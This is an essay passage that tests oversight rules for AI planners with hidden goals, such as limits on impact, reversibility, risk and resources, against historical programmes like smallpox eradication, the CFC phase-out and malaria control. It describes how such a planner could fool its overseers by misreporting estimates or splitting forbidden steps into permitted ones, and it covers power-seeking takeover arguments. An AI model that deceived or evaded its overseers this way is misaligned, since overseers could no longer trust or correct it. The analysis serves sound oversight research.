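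One reply is that people need not consider effects they cannot foresee, and James Lenman has defended a view of this kind. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that it is hard to say what "foresee" means. If it means that the probability exceeds a fixed cut-off, then someone may ignore a chance just below the cut-off that pressing a button will kill one person, or even the same chance that it will kill a million.

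Others deny that the driver does these distant harms, because other people's free choices and a very complicated chain of causes come between the drive and a fatal crash decades later. But someone who sells weapons to a brutal dictator seems to do harm through the dictator's choices. And if pressing a button on a stage magician's box leaves an audience member dead, the person who pressed it killed them, even if the box contains a million unknown mechanisms. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues for a different limit on responsibility. We might blame the arms trader, but we don't blame every supply chain that made a murder possible, and a mother's schoolteacher did not cause her child's birth. This fits how people ordinarily talk about causes, though overseers would still have to decide which consequences to attribute to a plan.

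The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) sets out another reply, suggested by David O'Brien, which relies on the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine treats harm that someone intends, or uses as a means, as worse than harm they merely foresee. Shoppers do not intend car crashes, so the special rule against harm does not apply to them. The post's author doubts that this gives non-consequentialists everything they want, since most would also forbid running over one person on the way to rescuing five. The reply also does not help with a hidden-goal planner, because the overseers don't know what the planner intends.

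Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the behaviour raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand. On this view, the drive to the supermarket is permissible because it is as likely to save any given stranger as to kill them. MacAskill and Mogensen had objected to a similar idea with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A town buys an ambulance whose on-board AI won't let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would kill more people among its patients. Everybody in town may be safer on average, but most people would think it wrong to run such an ambulance.

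Unruh's view is the most useful of these replies for overseers, because applying it means comparing risks that they might be able to estimate. Like Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy, it leaves out changes that nobody can predict. Overseers who adopted it would have to check the plan's details as well as the average risk, in case the plan contained something like the ambulance's brakes.

Staying still may not even count as merely allowing things to happen. If an earthquake throws you on top of somebody and you lie there until they suffocate, you have killed them. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they are not totally confident their argument supports immobility, but they think anything it supports instead would be nearly as unattractive.

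Their solution is to work for the very long-term future. The expected benefits of preventing human extinction, for example, could be large enough to outweigh the unforeseen harms of trying. A person would then have to devote almost every action to future generations.

### Small risks that add up

Overseers could forbid any step whose chance of causing permanent harm is above some cut-off, instead of forbidding permanent harm outright. Jackson and Smith (2006) found a difficulty with such cut-offs in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, and Tarsney retells their example in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are coming down a mountain by different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe that you ought to kill a skier who is doing this on purpose and must never kill one who is doing it by accident, but you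 can't tell whether either skier is acting on purpose.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 9 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one but not both, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person would then be 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent.

Lowering the cut-off for each step only means that it takes more steps for the risk to build up. If the limit is 1 per cent and every step of a plan carries a 0.9 per cent risk of permanent harm, every step passes, but after a hundred independent steps the chance of at least one permanent harm is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60 per cent.

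Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows why an absolute prohibition is hard to apply without a probability cut-off. If it forbids every act with any chance of causing the prohibited outcome, nearly every act is wrong, because almost nothing has a probability of exactly zero. If it forbids only acts that are certain to cause that outcome, it almost never applies. Huemer's example is punishing the innocent. A court that demanded absolute certainty could never convict anybody, but if each conviction carries a 0.01 per cent chance of error, a million convictions will punish about a hundred innocent people.

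One response is to limit the total risk. If the overseers allow a 10 per cent risk for a whole plan, the plan can contain eleven steps at 0.9 per cent each but not twelve. A plan of a thousand equally risky steps would have to keep each one to about one chance in ten thousand. This works for a single plan, though it favours short plans over long ones. Huemer objects that it becomes absurd across a whole society. If every court had to count the risks that all other courts had taken, the standard of proof would rise towards certainty as the number of trials grew. If each jury counted only its own risks, the standard would depend on who was on the jury.

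Another response is to limit the risk to each person. Huemer imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. If the limit is 10 per cent per person, the soldier must choose the city, because each inhabitant faces only a 10 per cent risk. A planner under such a limit could likewise get a very harmful plan approved by spreading the risk across enough people.

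Tarsney prefers to judge each choice on its own, so you may shoot both skiers. He holds this even if you could kill both with one bullet, since you are still making two choices. But if one bullet for both is your only option, you face a single choice with a 17 per cent risk and must not fire. He accepts that this is very counterintuitive. Judging choices separately would be dangerous in a rule for AI plans, because the planner could divide a forbidden step into several permitted ones.

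Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a harm that is sure to happen counts against an act with finite weight W, then a probability p of that harm counts with weight p × W, and a large enough benefit can outweigh it. This removes the paradox, but it also removes the fixed limit, and overseers would have to set W and trust someone's estimate of the benefit.

### The precautionary principle

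Governments have tried to write similar rules for technology. A strong precautionary principle requires them to restrict any activity that might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the restriction is expensive. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. For example, a government that took the principle literally could neither allow spraying with the insecticide DDT, which may harm people and wildlife, nor ban it, since a ban may leave people to die of malaria. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

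Defenders of the precautionary principle usually reply that they never meant anything so strong. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, adds that the principle must not recommend a precaution that the same version of the principle would forbid. If a ban on DDT might cause harm as serious as the harm it prevents, the principle does not support the ban.

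Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, proposed in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The possible disasters must also be realistic. A hidden-goal planner may meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. How much people care about the gains depends on how well their lives are already going. Someone comfortable may be content to go without an AI's help, but a parent whose child has malaria probably is not.

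These replies answer the charge that precaution forbids everything. But each narrower principle requires a judgment about which harms are serious, how burdensome the precaution is or which disasters are realistic, so none gives overseers a condition they could check without understanding the plan.

### What the inaction baseline hides

With an inaction baseline, doing nothing always has an impact of zero. Suppose malaria kills a thousand children a year in some region. An AI that prevents those deaths permanently changes a thousand lives a year, and all of that counts as impact. The deaths are irreversible too, but they are part of the baseline, so an AI that leaves the region alone scores zero. An overseer who approves only low-scoring plans could let the deaths continue for decades without breaking any rule.

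The baseline can also cause harm after a plan has begun. If an AI saves a patient's life, the baseline is still the world without the AI, where the patient died. Naiff and Goel call this the offsetting problem. An agent that has had a large impact has a reason to reverse it, whatever harm the reversal does. Some offsetting is welcome, as when a robot closes the door it opened on its way to the shops. Reversing an old change is more dangerous because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

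Overseers can instead measure impact against what would happen if the AI stopped now, which removes the reason to undo old changes. But a self-driving car that stops steering on a bend will crash, so the crash becomes the baseline and keeping the car on the road counts as an impact. A clinic that stops halfway through a course of treatment may likewise leave its patients worse off than if they had never started. The overseers also have to decide how far ahead to look, since a short window leaves out delayed effects.

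Naiff and Goel also consider measuring change against the state of the world when the AI started. A death the AI could have prevented would then count as a change, but so would a child growing up. The AI would have a reason to keep everything from changing, including people.

Overseers could keep the inaction baseline and also list the permanent losses they expect if they reject the plan. They could use past records to estimate the losses from malaria. The list would not be value-agnostic, because somebody has to decide which permanent changes are losses. It would also give a planner with a hidden goal a reason to exaggerate the losses from doing nothing.

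### Putting a price on irreversibility

Economists can weigh an act's irreversibility against its benefits instead of forbidding the act. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Development is permanent, but people who wait can still develop the area later, when they know more. Arrow and Fisher showed that this difference should make even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk more reluctant to develop now. The advantage of deciding later with better information is an example of option value.

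Suppose a village could drain a marsh to get rid of its mosquitoes. There is an even chance that this gains 100, because malaria disappears, or loses 80, because the fish disappear and the malaria doesn't. Draining the marsh now has an expected value of

½ × 100 − ½ × 80 = 10.

The villagers could instead spend a season finding out which it will be. The delay costs them 10 per cent of the gain, so success is worth 90, and if the news is bad they leave the marsh alone and get 0. The expected value of waiting is

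½ × 90 + ½ × 0 = 45.

Draining now gives up an option worth 45 to get something worth 10, so the villagers should wait. Waiting would still be better if the delay reduced the gain by 70 per cent, since half of 30 is 15, which is more than 10.

Unlike a ban, this penalty allows an irreversible plan to go ahead immediately if it is good enough. With a 95 per cent chance of success, draining now is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 80 = 91, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 90 = 85.5. If the chance of success is p, draining now is worth 180p − 80 and waiting is worth 90p. The villagers should therefore drain now if p is above 8/9, or about 89 per cent.

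Sunstein later used option value to defend a narrower precautionary principle for irreversible harms. Option value explains why people should give up something to keep their options open, and why there is a limit to how much they should give up. In the marsh case, waiting is much better than acting now, but both are better than never acting, which is worth 0.

A planner with a hidden goal of draining the marsh now could reverse the decision by lying about any one of three estimates. It could claim a 95 per cent chance of success when the true chance was 50. It could put the possible loss at 5 instead of 80, which would make draining now appear to be worth 47.5. Or it could say that waiting would reduce the gain by nine tenths, which would make waiting appear to be worth only 5.

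Waiting also helps only if the villagers learn the truth. If the planner runs the study but reports success regardless of the result, the villagers will still drain the marsh, only a season late. Waiting is then worth ½ × 90 − ½ × 80 = 5, which is less than the value of draining it at once.

Draining a marsh is familiar enough that the villagers could ask other villages that have done it and make their own estimates, but they could not do this for a plan that relied on biology only the planner understood.

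## Whether large benefits require irreversible, costly and wide-reaching plans

People have carried out enough very beneficial plans to test Premise 2 of the objection, that large benefits need a large footprint. Smallpox eradication, the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, the AlphaFold protein database and malaria control differ in what they cost, how far they reached and how easily people could have reversed them. It also matters whether the benefit depended on the large footprint or merely came with it.

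A programme counts as reversible here if people could stop it and the disease or chemical would then return. The lives it has already saved are a permanent change, but that is true of any plan that saves lives.

### Smallpox and measles

In 1967 smallpox infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people and killed perhaps 1.5 to 2 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign that January, and the last natural case occurred less than eleven years later. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in WHO's history of the campaign, puts international spending at $98 million and spending by the affected countries at about $200 million. The total of about $298 million averages $23 million a year over thirteen years, and equals $150 to $200 for each person who died of smallpox in 1967.

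Smallpox itself cost far more than the campaign against it. The chapter's estimate for 1967 is over $1,350 million, though most of that is lost productivity extrapolated from a study of India. A better-documented figure comes from the United States, which had no smallpox but spent $150 million in 1968 on protecting itself, half the cost of the whole campaign.

The campaign had to be wide-reaching, however. Bangladesh stopped transmission in 1970, but smallpox returned in 1972, when refugees came back after the war of independence. Travellers from South Africa started an epidemic in Botswana. As long as smallpox survived anywhere, every other country had to keep vaccinating or risk an outbreak. Health workers gave half a billion vaccinations in ten years, according to the WHO figures in Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020).

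Most of this work was easy to stop. Governments ran their own programmes and changed them as they learned, and 17 of the first 21 countries in western and central Africa were free of smallpox within two years. Vaccination did permanently harm a few people. Nine Americans died of it in 1968, when about 14 million were vaccinated. But the campaign released nothing that could have carried on without the vaccinators.

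Only the result was meant to be permanent. Governments would give up vaccination only if they were sure the disease was gone, so WHO had independent commissions check countries at least two years after their last known case. People could still undo the result. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, keep the virus, and in 1978 an infection from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed a woman. Most people born since then have never had the vaccine, so more people would lack immunity in a new outbreak than in 1967.

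In 1958, a Soviet delegate made the financial case for ending smallpox permanently. *Development of the Global Programme, 1958-1966*, another chapter of the WHO history, recounts his argument that countries that only controlled the disease would have to spend large sums on vaccinating and revaccinating their people. Eradication allowed countries to stop these vaccinations.

Measles vaccination has brought a benefit comparable to smallpox eradication without eradicating the disease. It has saved more than 60 million lives since 2000, according to WHO figures in Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). At 2 million deaths a year, smallpox would have taken thirty years to kill that many people. The programme is also very easy to reverse, which makes it safer but also makes its gains easier to lose. In 2025, 59 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks,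 and 11 of them had been declared measles-free. Health workers have to vaccinate a new group of children every year for as long as the virus exists.

So permanence was not necessary for saving tens of millions of lives. It was necessary for saving them without paying for vaccination indefinitely.

### Introducing CFCs and getting rid of them

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, began as a safety measure. Early refrigerators used gases that could poison a household or catch fire. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that CFCs could replace these gases and would do neither. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, spray cans and foam.

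Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland found the danger in 1974. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. In the simplest version of what follows, each chlorine atom destroys ozone and comes out unchanged:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone levels over Antarctica were falling steeply every spring.

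Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first it required them only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Amendments then required richer countries to phase them out completely by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010, and every member of the United Nations joined. The treaty's fund for developing countries has paid out more than $4 billion, and manufacturers also bore costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency expects the treaty to prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

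Here too the benefit depended on wide participation, since all countries share one atmosphere. If half the world had stopped production and the other half had expanded it, the ozone layer would have kept thinning. The phase-out is reversible, and some manufacturers did reverse it. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

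The introduction of CFCs did enormous harm, and their phase-out prevented more. Both changes were global and will affect the atmosphere for generations, so an overseer who knew only their size and duration could not have told which one to allow.

A limit on each separate plan might even have allowed the plans that damaged the ozone layer. Installing a single refrigerator looks harmless because it holds a small amount of gas, costs little and stands in one kitchen. A plan to close CFC factories on every continent would have exceeded almost any limit on reach. Measuring each plan's effects against inaction doesn't help either. A 2009 simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues found that two thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065 without the treaty, so the phase-out was an enormous change relative to that baseline.

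Reversibility is a better test than reach in this case. People could have restarted the factories within a few years, but they could not have recovered the gas, and one common CFC stays in the atmosphere for about a century. An overseer in 1928 who insisted on being able to recover every gram might have kept CFCs out of spray cans. But CFCs seemed harmless then, so nobody had a reason to insist on this. A rule strict enough to block them anyway would also have blocked many gases that really were harmless.

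### AlphaFold and what people do with it

Before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, biologists could spend months or years finding one protein's shape by experiment. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database with more than 350,000 predicted shapes, and a year later they expanded it to over 200 million.

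Training AlphaFold took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), by John Jumper and colleagues. That figure leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over the previous fifty years. Still, it is a small amount of computing for a tool that researchers all over the world use. It is harder to say how many patients AlphaFold has helped so far.

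Publication was the irreversible part, because DeepMind cannot take back files that people have downloaded. It could instead have kept the files and answered questions about one protein at a time, a service it could have stopped at any moment. Researchers who study thousands of proteins at once would have lost a lot, but many others would have noticed little difference. The benefit depended mostly on how many people could use the predictions.

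AlphaFold only produces coordinates. If overseers count only what AlphaFold itself does, its footprint is some electricity and a file, and it is a counterexample to premise 2. If they also count what people do with the file, the footprint includes any drug a company designs from it and everyone who takes the drug.

Most of the expense may come from the work people do after the AI has done its part. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that medicine already has more scientists than it can supply with laboratory space and experiments. She expects narrow AI tools, such as those that predict whether a compound is toxic, to help against cancer, but thinks experiments, data and funding would still be in short supply even with far more intelligence. If she is right, an AI's contribution to a cure could be inexpensive and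 limited in scope even if the whole effort was expensive and wide-reaching.

Doctors, regulators and companies make the later decisions, and each can refuse, which is a reason to count only the AI's own work. But this is a weak safeguard against a planner with hidden goals, whose plans always take effect through other people or systems. Instructions for making a dangerous organism, for example, would count only as a file. AlphaFold is easier to trust because its output is narrow and testable. A laboratory can check a protein shape it predicts, much as a program can check a mathematical proof, but no such test exists for a four-hundred-page treatment plan.

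### Three ways to control malaria

Malaria killed 610,000 people in 2024, 95 per cent of them in Africa. Global Issues' *Malaria* (2025) reported that spending on malaria that year was $3.9 billion, or 42 per cent of the target. WHO's *World Malaria Report 2025* (2025) estimates that more than a million deaths were averted in the same year. Dividing spending by deaths averted gives a little under $4,000 per death averted. This is a rough guide, since nets from earlier years were still in use, and WHO thinks rising living standards and urbanisation also helped.

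Insecticide-treated bed nets are the easiest method to stop. A health ministry can give them to one district and not to the next, and they wear out after a few years. In Malawi, reported malaria cases fell from about 2.4 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.8 million in the first half of 2026. allAfrica's *Malawi Records Sharp Drop in Malaria Cases* (2026) reports that the head of the national programme credited the nets distributed in 2024 and 2025, together with awareness campaigns. A change over one year could also have other causes.

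But somebody has to keep buying nets, and mosquitoes evolve resistance to the insecticide, which kills the susceptible ones and leaves the resistant ones to breed. Rai reports in *Global malaria surge* that resistance is already making nets and spraying less effective. Newer nets, which use additional chemicals to counter resistance, make up 84 per cent of those now distributed, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026). A ministry could stop handing out nets, but it would have no practical way to make the mosquitoes susceptible again.

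Self-limiting releases use sterile or genetically modified male mosquitoes to reduce wild populations. In South Africa, scientists have spent ten years learning to breed and sterilise males of a species that bites and rests outdoors, where nets and indoor spraying miss it. A wild female mates only once, so she leaves no offspring if her mate is sterile (Wits University's *The future of malaria control is … more mosquitoes?*, 2026). In Djibouti, the British company Oxitec uses a genetic method. Only female mosquitoes bite, and Oxitec's males pass on a gene that kills their daughters before adulthood. Oxitec began releases there in May 2024, and in October 2026 the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced a three-year study of whether modified mosquitoes could reduce malaria in the country (LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*).

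The best evidence that such releases prevent illness comes from dengue, a different disease. In Singapore, researchers randomly chose eight of fifteen clusters of high-rise housing and released male mosquitoes there whose mates lay eggs that never hatch. Dengue cases in those clusters fell to roughly a third of the number elsewhere, according to ScienceBlog's *Singapore fought dengue by releasing more mosquitoes*. Fifteen clusters is a small sample, and residents knew which areas had the mosquitoes. The researchers also had to release males twice a week for about two years, which is easier in a city than in a country with thousands of scattered villages.

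A gene drive needs far fewer releases because it spreads by itself. An ordinary gene passes from a parent with one copy to half of the offspring. A drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome as well, so nearly all of the offspring inherit it. Suppose that a fraction q of the gene copies in a population carry the drive, that mosquitoes mate at random, and that the copying succeeds with probability e. A fraction 2q(1 − q) of mosquitoes then have one copy with the drive and one without, and they pass the drive to (1 + e)/2 of their offspring. In the next generation the fraction is

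q′ = q² + 2q(1 − q) × (1 + e)/2 = q + eq(1 − q).

If e is 0.95 and the drive starts in 1 per cent of copies, it reaches about 25 per cent after five generations and 98 per cent after nine. Without the drive, e is 0 and the gene stays at 1 per cent. If the gene, still without the drive, also reduces its carriers' offspring by a fifth, it drops to roughly 0.1 per cent over the same nine generations. Real mosquitoes are spread over long distances and can evolve resistance to a drive, so the formula describes the drive's tendency to spread but not its likely speed.

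Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild, according to UA.News' *African countries seek control over gene drive decisions*. Target Malaria, one of the main research groups, hopes for field trials by 2030. In January 2026 a team in Tanzania reported in *Gene-drive-capable mosquitoes suppress patient-derived malaria in Tanzania* that local mosquitoes with an added gene strongly inhibited malaria parasites from infected children. The drive worked only when a second strain supplied an enzyme, and all the work took place in a sealed laboratory. The researchers plan to test the antimalarial gene outdoors without the drive first, so that it would die out if something went wrong. That trial could start in early 2027 at the earliest, according to Imperial College London's *Mosquito modification programme aiming to eliminate malaria receives US$15m*.

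A government can easily stop a self-limiting trial, as Burkina Faso's did in 2025. Target Malaria released a small number of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive there on 11 August. The authorities suspended the work a week later and ended the project on 22 August, according to MESA's *Target Malaria Ac(PMB) trial support*. A researcher had told Medical Xpress (2024) that these mosquitoes would have no effect on malaria because they carried no drive. The trial was easy to stop partly because the mosquitoes could do so little. Meanwhile, malaria deaths in the country fell by 44 per cent between 2024 and 2025, to just under 2,000. In allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), the charity Malaria Consortium attributed the fall to everybody's combined efforts.

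Overseers who want a plan to be both inexpensive and easy to reverse may find that no method is both. Suppose bed nets for a region cost 10 a year, a gene drive costs 50 once, and either would control malaria for twenty years. A spending limit of 100 over the twenty years rules out the nets, which would cost 200, and a rule requiring reversibility rules out the gene drive. Either rule alone would leave a useful plan, but together they leave none. If the overseers instead limit spending to 10 a year, the nets are allowed, even though they still cost 200 over the whole period.

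The difference in cost is uncertain. A Target Malaria representative told Capital Markets in Africa that a gene drive would be very cost-efficient because people would not have to keep releasing mosquitoes. By then the project had received $70 million from the Gates Foundation, which is less than 2 per cent of what the world spent on malaria in 2024. But that money paid for research, and nobody knows what it would cost to deploy a drive across Africa, monitor it and compensate people if it did harm.

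Waiting can also close off options. Djibouti had 27 malaria cases in 2012, just before an invasive mosquito that thrives in cities arrived. In 2020 it had more than 70,000. Many experts now think it is too late to eradicate the mosquito from Africa or even contain it, according to the El País article *Un mosquito invasor se está propagando con alarmante rapidez*.

### Permanent goals, means and side effects

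People call smallpox eradication, gene drives and insecticide resistance irreversible, but the permanent change plays a different role in each. The permanent absence of smallpox was the goal, and vaccinators reached it through vaccination, which they could stop. A gene drive uses a permanent change as a means to reduce malaria. Insecticide resistance is an unwanted side effect.

A gene drive could spread through every mosquito in a region and still fail if the parasite evolved a way round the antimalarial gene. People would then have permanently altered mosquitoes and still have malaria. An older campaign against the mosquito that carries yellow fever and dengue also failed to last. Governments in South America had largely eliminated the mosquito by the 1960s, but it returned because budgets lapsed and some countries, including the United States, had never got rid of it. Some of the campaign's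 pollution outlasted its benefit, since the insecticide DDT turned out to accumulate in the environment, as Pueyo notes in *Weapons of Mosquito Destruction*.

| Programme | Hard to undo | Cost | Reach | Stages | What the benefit depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication | The goal: no smallpox in nature | About $300 million | Every country | Country by country | Complete reach; permanence ended the need to vaccinate |
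| CFC phase-out | Little; factories could restart | Over $4 billion in aid, plus industry's costs | Every country | Cuts over two decades | Nearly complete reach, kept up for decades |
| AlphaFold database | The means: published files | Small for computing; much earlier laboratory work | Worldwide | 350,000 structures, then 200 million | Wide access |
| Bed nets | A side effect: resistance | Continues every year | As many districts as people choose | District by district | Regular replacement |
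| Self-limiting mosquitoes | Little, if they work as designed | Repeated releases | A town or district at a time | Small trials first | Repeated releases |
| Gene drives | The means: a spreading gene | Few releases, after long research | Wherever the mosquitoes breed | Still in the laboratory | Spread without further help |

Overseers could forbid irreversible means and side effects but allow an irreversible goal. Smallpox eradication would then pass the reversibility test, but a gene drive would not. However, a planner could describe any permanent change as the goal, so the overseers would have to name the goal themselves before seeing the plan. This condition, like a list of permanent losses, is not value-agnostic. Most people would agree to end smallpox, but the decision is harder for a species of mosquito. Ali Tapsoba, who represents a coalition in Burkina Faso that monitors biotechnology,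 wants a moratorium on gene-drive research because reducing the number of mosquitoes might affect the environment unpredictably.

### Which benefits need a large footprint

Famous successes are a biased sample. People remember smallpox eradication partly because it was so big, and they forget many large campaigns that failed. For example, the WHO ran a global programme from 1955 to 1969 to eradicate malaria, then gave up. Small plans that worked well attract little attention too. So a list like this one cannot show how often large plans succeed, or what share of large benefits comes from them. It also contains only plans that people thought of, and an AI might find cheaper or more local ones.

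The bias matters less for the claim that every large benefit needs a large footprint, because one good counterexample would refute it. Stanislav Petrov's decision in September 1983 may be one. A Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. His report required no resources and involved a few people in one command chain, and he could have corrected it minutes later. It may have prevented a nuclear war, though his superiors might have waited anyway. But if the footprint includes consequences, the report affected everyone who would have died in that war.

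Most large benefits cannot come from one telephone call, because they consist of help for a great many people. Christian Lengeler's 2004 review of bed-net trials found that nets saved about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children they protected. At that rate, saving a million lives takes

1,000,000 ÷ 0.0055 ≈ 182 million

child-years of protection. No cleverness in the planning removes the need to reach those children, though a more effective method would reduce the number.

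Like other ordinary benefits, this one can be split among small plans. About 18,000 districts, each protecting 10,000 children, would be enough. Oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salt for people with severe diarrhoea, can be split even further. It costs pennies, and a parent can stop giving it at any time. By common estimates, it has saved tens of millions of lives.

Premise 2 therefore fails as a claim about all three parts of the footprint together. Smallpox eradication was cheap for what it achieved, measles vaccination is reversible, and bed nets can go to one district at a time. A weaker version of the premise holds, because a benefit to very many people needs a wide total reach, either in the plan itself or in what others do with its results. That reach rules out a useful plan only if people cannot divide the work into pieces that each do some good.

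Smallpox eradication and the ozone treaty were hard to divide in this way. Vaccinating one country saved lives there, but vaccination could end everywhere only after the last country had eliminated the disease. A country that gave up CFCs gained very little until others did the same.

None of these programmes was pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense. The ozone treaty is the closest precedent for what he wants, because it stopped people everywhere from making something dangerous. It worked only because nearly every country took part. If preventing dangerous AI is a similar task, it will also need a very wide reach.

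## Whether effective plans for hard tasks run through gaining power

The people who devised smallpox eradication, the ozone treaty and the bed-net programmes considered only plans they were willing to carry out. An AI that searches for anything that works could consider many others. Some AI safety researchers think that most plans for achieving something very hard involve gaining power, and that most ways of gaining power are bad for people. This claim is a stronger form of premise 2, because the footprint of such plans would be harmful as well as large.

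### The argument from the space of plans

Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, sets out the argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the AI safety researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nobody has chosen a plan from the list yet, so no agent's motives come into it. His argument has roughly three premises:

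1. Almost no possible plans would cure cancer.
2. Most of those that would cure it involve gaining resources, such as money, computers or influence, because these help with almost any hard task.
3. Most ways of gaining resources harm people. Human values are complicated, so a plan has to meet many detailed conditions to respect them, and few plans do so by chance.

He concludes that a search for plans that work will usually find a harmful one. For example, a plan could pay for cancer research by selling a useful product or by emptying other people's bank accounts.

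"Most" has to mean something like "nearly all" here. If 60 per cent of working plans gain resources and 60 per cent of those do so harmfully, only 36 per cent of working plans are harmful in this way.

Even then, the conclusion allows for some harmless plans, so invariants may still leave room for useful ones, but it suggests that these would be hard to find. Raemon considers a researcher who expects to read the AI's plans and reject the unfriendly ones. The researcher might not be able to tell which plans are unfriendly, and might have to read a great many before finding a good one. Wentworth suspects that people imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding about half of them reasonable.

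If checkers make mistakes, a much larger share of the plans they approve will be harmful when harmless plans are rare. Suppose they approve every harmless plan and 1 per cent of harmful ones. If half of the plans are harmless, about 99 per cent of the approved plans will be harmless. If only one plan in a thousand is harmless, the checkers will approve about ten harmful plans for each harmless one, so only about 9 per cent of the approved plans will be harmless.

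A resource ceiling would rule out plans that gain a lot of money or influence, even if those plans fooled the checkers. But if Wentworth is right, the ceiling would also rule out most of the plans that work.

### Danger without an agent

Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed a similar argument in writing in 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI might be safer if it only wrote plans for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how the AI would select those plans. He thought that if it selected them for their results, it would make no obvious difference whether a DNA sequence went straight to a laboratory or a person first retyped it into an email.

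Yudkowsky suggested imagining a machine with no mind, a kind of faulty time machine that produces whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. If killing its builders would lead to more paperclips, the machine may produce outputs that kill them, even though it doesn't dislike them. In his view, the danger comes from a fact about the world, that some effective ways to make paperclips involve killing people.

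Ngo then proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. People would describe an imaginary situation and a goal, and the planner would describe how to get from one to the other. Yudkowsky agreed that this planner would be noticeably less dangerous if anybody could build it. But someone could enter the real situation as the hypothetical one, and the planner would then produce dangerous plans without any change to its workings.

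In a later exchange, Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much it helps to have people carry out the plans themselves. Shah pointed out that such a plan can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for the people following it to notice where it leads. He thought there was a real chance that an AI could help with a pivotal act before its plans became that complicated. Yudkowsky thought that a plan powerful enough to save the world would be dangerous even if people carried it out, and that an AI limited to weaker plans would be practically useless.

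Shah's point is persuasive for plans whose power comes from many people cooperating. The Montreal Protocol had enormous effects, and any government could read it before signing, but writing it didn't require AI.

### Replacing cancer with chess

Ngo noticed that Raemon's post contains no facts about cancer. In a comment, he proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks:

- beat a grandmaster at chess
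- write a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers
- found a billion-dollar company
- found a ten-trillion-dollar company
- take over the United States
- solve the alignment problem
- take over the galaxy

The premises sound just as plausible for chess. Very few sequences of moves beat a grandmaster, and money and influence would help, since a rich player could bribe the opponent. Yet chess programs have beaten grandmasters for decades without gaining either. Ngo concludes that the argument clearly fails for chess, and guesses that it also fails for the poem and the Riemann hypothesis. He is willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy, but asks what makes curing cancer more like that than like chess.

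Ngo's question is about the first AI that can do each task. Some readers replied that an extremely powerful AI would be dangerous even if people only asked it to play chess. He agreed, but said that this tells us very little about chess, because such an AI would be dangerous whatever its task. If a much weaker AI can do a task well, nobody needs to build the dangerous one to do it.

One commenter hopes that AI will be better at science than at taking over the world. Humans were better at taking over the world, which we did before proving the Riemann hypothesis. Another commenter objected that we may have been less interested in the Riemann hypothesis than in conquest. A fairer comparison would be between a species devoted to proving it and a species devoted to conquest.

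Ngo had made a similar point to Yudkowsky in 2021. He argued that evolution did little to make human brains good at science, so it should be easier to build an AI that matches Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but thought that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far they can develop one without the other.

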